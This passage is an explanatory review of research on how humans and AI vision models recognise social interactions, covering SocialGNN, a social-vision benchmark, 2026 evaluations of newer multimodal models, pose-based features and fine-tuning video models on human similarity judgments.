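This fits the idea that people first form a quick visual impression and then reason about goals, with both regions involved in both stages. The timing evidence is still preliminary. These brain scans measure changes in blood flow that lag behind neural activity by several seconds, so signals from neighbouring windows blur together. Malik and colleagues note that they can't tell whether each region performs both kinds of computation or the two exchange results too quickly for the scanner to separate.

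## Isik's argument that AI vision needs relational structure

Malik and Isik built SocialGNN to explain human vision, but they also drew a lesson for AI from it. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. People can recognize social interactions by visual processing alone.
2. Ordinary neural networks don't match people's judgments, even with the same visual information as SocialGNN.
3. A similar network matches people much better once it computes over a graph.
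4. AI vision systems therefore need relational structure of this kind.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow directly. The graph helped small networks that learned from a few hundred videos, and a built-in bias matters most when examples are scarce. A much larger network might learn about relations from its training data.

Isik makes the argument more cautiously in public. In April 2025 she told Marketplace, an American public radio program, that AI "should be able to get there" and that its recent progress had been amazing. But she thought some of these problems might need a fundamentally different approach, rather than more data and bigger networks. She said that even babies have some of the basic abilities, and suggested that AI developers could learn from "the sort of structure we imbue on the world".

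### The benchmark behind the interview

The interview was about a benchmark that Garcia, McMahon and colleagues (2025) describe in *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans*. Isik is the paper's senior author. The team tested 348 image models, eight video models and a smaller group of language models on 250 three-second clips of people doing everyday things. At least ten people had rated each clip on questions such as how large the scene was, whether the people faced each other and whether they were communicating.

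The researchers ran each clip through a model and recorded the clip's embedding, the long list of numbers that the model computes internally. They used 200 clips to fit a linear regression that predicted the human ratings from those numbers, then checked its predictions on the other 50. For the language models, they replaced the videos with sentences that 150 people had written to describe them.

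Many vision models predicted the size of the scene about as well as human agreement allows, but they did worse on the social ratings. A language model was the best predictor of every rating of actions, interactions and mood. On average, language models were significantly better than vision models at predicting whether people were acting together, but not whether they were communicating. But language models poorly predicted brain activity in people who watched the clips, which gives some support to Isik's view that people do more than turn a scene into a verbal description.

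Among the image models, neither parameter count nor architecture type made a clear difference. That fits Isik's doubts about bigger networks, but the models differed in so many ways that the effect of size is hard to isolate.

Garcia and colleagues suggest that vision models could benefit from the relational structure that language already has, but their data give this idea only limited support. When they shuffled the words in the captions, which removes most of the information about who did what to whom, predictions of most ratings didn't get significantly worse. Captioners had been asked to describe the people's "actions and interactions", so the captions may have helped simply because they contained words like "talking".

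A low score on this benchmark means that a linear regression couldn't predict the ratings from the model's embedding. The model might still contain the information in another form. The best models also did better than Isik suggested in her interview, where she said that none did a great job of telling whether people were facing each other. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (Qin and Isik, 2025) lists results for nearly the same clips. Predictions from one version of CLIP, an OpenAI image model, correlate with human ratings at 0.78 for facing, 0.63 for communicating, and only 0.33 for physical interaction.

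The models are also old. The video models include SlowFast (2018) and TimeSformer (2021), and the benchmark included no general-purpose model that could watch a clip and answer questions about it.

### How newer models do

In 2026, several groups tested newer models on such questions. Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes on VLM*, asked models whether two people in an image were looking at each other. They scored the answers with F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. ChatGPT-5.4-Thinking scored 0.879 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.850, close to a specialized gaze network's 0.902. The models were less precise about gaze direction. Gemini's estimates were off by 16 degrees on average, compared with 11 for the specialized network.

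General-purpose models can thus extract from the image much of the mutual-gaze information that SocialGNN needed annotators to supply.

*PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 1,000 questions about videos of social situations. The eight proprietary models scored about 89 to 92 percent on questions that required linking speech, gaze and gestures to the right people. They scored only 33 to 48 percent on judging whether and when to respond to someone, though the scoring for those questions also deducts points for badly supported explanations. High scores on such tests don't always reflect good vision. One smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, got 64 percent of the answers right from the questions alone and 77 percent with the full video.

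*FriendBench*, by Girard, Zheng and colleagues (2026), provides the clearest sign of a remaining visual weakness. They asked people and 26 models to judge from 20-second clips whether each of 96 pairs of people had met before. The pairs were all discussing the same type of ice-breaker question. With sound and picture, the best model was right 66.7 percent of the time, compared with 60.9 percent for the average person and 71.9 percent for a majority vote of the raters. The difference between the best model and the majority vote could easily be chance.

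But people did about 4.5 points better with the picture than with sound alone, while the top model score was 66.7 percent in both conditions. Girard and colleagues conclude that models make too little use of visible behavior. That is plausible, although a 4.5-point gain is only about four clips out of 96 and would be hard to detect in a single model.

None of these general-purpose models has a built-in graph of people and objects, as far as their developers have disclosed. Most are transformers, which use the same learned function to compare every piece of the input with every other piece. A transformer is therefore a little like a graph network with an edge between every pair of nodes, but its nodes are image patches instead of people. Garcia and colleagues accept that transformers should in theory be able to capture relations, but suggest that their usual training tasks may not require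 them to do so.

The premise that ordinary networks fail to recognize interactions is therefore much weaker than it was in 2023. It still holds for small networks trained on little data, where the graph first proved useful.

### Edges without a graph

Even in small networks, the graph now looks less important than Malik and Isik first thought. Qin and colleagues tested a network called RNN Edge, which receives the same list of edges as VisualRNN-Rel but no information about where anyone is or what they look like. It does no graph computation, yet it did about as well as SocialGNN on PHASE and beat it on the two-way VACATION task (p < 0.001).

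This is surprising because VisualRNN-Rel gained nothing from that list. Malik and Isik concluded from this that giving a network relational information was not enough, but RNN Edge's results show that it can be enough if the network receives nothing else.

Qin and colleagues suggest that entity features might hinder the model because useful information is harder to extract from them than from the edges, and much of it duplicates what the edges already provide. This is plausible, because edges are only 20 of the 145 numbers that VisualRNN-Rel receives for each VACATION frame, and the model has few clips from which to learn which numbers matter. SocialGNN's graph may have helped mainly by making the model more likely to use the edges.

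However, Qin and colleagues also increased the training penalty on large weights from 0.05 to 0.2 to reduce overfitting, and on VACATION they gave SocialGNN 90 appearance numbers per entity instead of 20. They didn't retrain VisualRNN-Rel with the stronger penalty, which might have helped it too.

Another complication with the PHASE result is that RNN Edge may have learned patterns in the simulated agents' behavior that human viewers don't use. Joint carrying and tugs-of-war can involve the same contacts, so the model has to tell them apart by when contacts start and stop.

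Qin and colleagues then applied the networks they had trained on VACATION to the benchmark's 250 clips, after marking heads, objects and gaze directions by hand. SocialGNN and RNN Edge both predicted ratings of facing and communicating better than VisualRNN did. They also beat the benchmark's best vision model, which has 304 million parameters, but that comparison favors the two networks because human annotators had already worked out who was looking at whom. SocialGNN predicted facing better than RNN Edge did (p = 0.006), so the graph and the entity features can still improve predictions.

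### Twelve numbers for two people

Hand-marked gaze isn't much use to an AI system that has to work from raw video, so Qin and Isik used existing software to estimate the 3D positions of 45 points on each person's body. For two people, this gives 45 × 3 × 2 = 270 numbers, which they averaged over the clip.

They then reduced each person to six numbers: the position of the point between the eyes (x, y, z) and the direction the person was facing (dx, dy, dz). A linear regression on these twelve numbers predicted human ratings almost as well as one on all 270, with correlations only 0.03 lower on average. When they removed depth, leaving only two-dimensional positions and directions, the correlations were 0.29 lower than with the full set.

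Qin and Isik also added the twelve numbers to the embeddings of about 350 vision networks, and most of the networks improved:

| Human rating | Average gain in correlation | Networks that improved |
|---|---|---|
| People facing each other | 0.29 | 99% |
| Communicating | 0.15 | 92% |
| Distance between people | 0.08 | 87% |
| Physical interaction | 0.08 | 66% |
| Size of the scene | 0.06 | 92% |

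This method doesn't use a graph. Each number describes one person, and the regression can relate two people only by adding and subtracting these numbers, for instance to compare the directions they face. The relation between people still matters, but the network doesn't need a special architecture to represent it.

Representing positions and directions explicitly seems to help. Qin and Isik found that the output of the network that estimates the body points was one of the best predictors of human ratings, but its internal embeddings did worse than those of the average vision network. The embeddings probably already contained much of the information, but in a form that a linear regression couldn't use. The same could be true of other networks that scored badly on the benchmark.

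Qin and Isik conclude that more human-like vision may require explicit representations of pose as well as larger models and datasets. Their evidence comes from only 47 three-second test clips. Their method also averages over each clip, which discards movement, so it can't recognize interactions that depend on how one person responds to another over time.

### Training instead of built-in structure

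If vision networks already contain much of the relevant information, the right training might bring it out without a new architecture. Kathy Garcia and Isik tested this in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, which they revised in May 2026.

They showed 245 people three of the benchmark's clips at a time and asked them to choose the odd one out, which gave 49,484 judgments. If someone picks clip k from clips i, j and k, they have treated i and j as the most similar pair. The researchers then trained video models to arrange the clips in the same way, using the loss

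L = max(0, d(i, j) − d(i, k) + 0.2)

where d is the distance between two clips' embeddings, defined as one minus their cosine similarity. Training tries to make L as small as possible, and it reaches zero only when i is closer to j than to k by at least 0.2. For example, if d(i, j) is 0.5 and d(i, k) is 0.6, the order is right but the gap is too small. L is then 0.1, and training moves i closer to j and further from k.

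This loss uses one set of three clips at a time. Six times in each pass through the data, the researchers added a second loss based on representational similarity analysis. This loss falls as the model's distances between 24 clips correlate more closely with distances based on people's judgments. The researchers left the original model unchanged and trained only small added components, which make up less than 2 percent of its parameters.

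They tested the models on 50 clips held out of training. V-JEPA 2.1, a video model from Meta, explained 0.058 of the variance in people's similarity judgments before fine-tuning and 0.165 after. The consistency of the human judgments set a ceiling of 0.213. The improvement is large partly because V-JEPA 2.1 started so low. CLIP rose from 0.127 to 0.156 with the same method.

The models might have learned only what a caption of each clip would contain. To check this, Garcia and Isik repeated the training with a language model in place of the human raters, having it choose the odd one out by comparing captions. V-JEPA 2.1 reached 0.123 this way, and they conclude that learning from captions can't explain their main result. It can't explain all of it, but the caption-trained version still achieved about 60 percent of the improvement, so much of what the model learned from people may also be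 available in words.

The test most relevant to SocialGNN used the PHASE animations, which contain no faces or human bodies. Garcia and Isik kept the fine-tuned V-JEPA 2.1 fixed and trained a simple classifier on its embeddings of 400 animations. On the 100 generalization videos, accuracy was 81 percent, compared with 55 percent before fine-tuning and 76 percent for SocialGNN. The classifier learned from as many labeled animations as SocialGNN did, so calling this "zero-shot" transfer, as they do, is generous. The five-point lead over SocialGNN could be due to chance, but V-JEPA 2.1 worked from pixels, without the simulator's records that SocialGNN relies on.

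This is strong evidence that a vision model doesn't need a built-in graph to make these judgments, but it doesn't show that relations are unimportant. Human raters compared whole clips without specifying which people or objects were related, so the model may have learned to represent those relations by itself. After fine-tuning, its attention spread from a single spot to both people, their hands and the direction of their gaze. This suggests that it did, though attention maps are an unreliable guide to what a network computes.

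Garcia and Isik now describe social perception as a latent property of video models that the right training makes accessible. This fits Isik's doubts about scale better than the case for graphs. V-JEPA 2, the model that V-JEPA 2.1 builds on, learned from about a million hours of video but matched people's judgments poorly until Garcia and Isik fine-tuned it on comparisons of 200 short clips.
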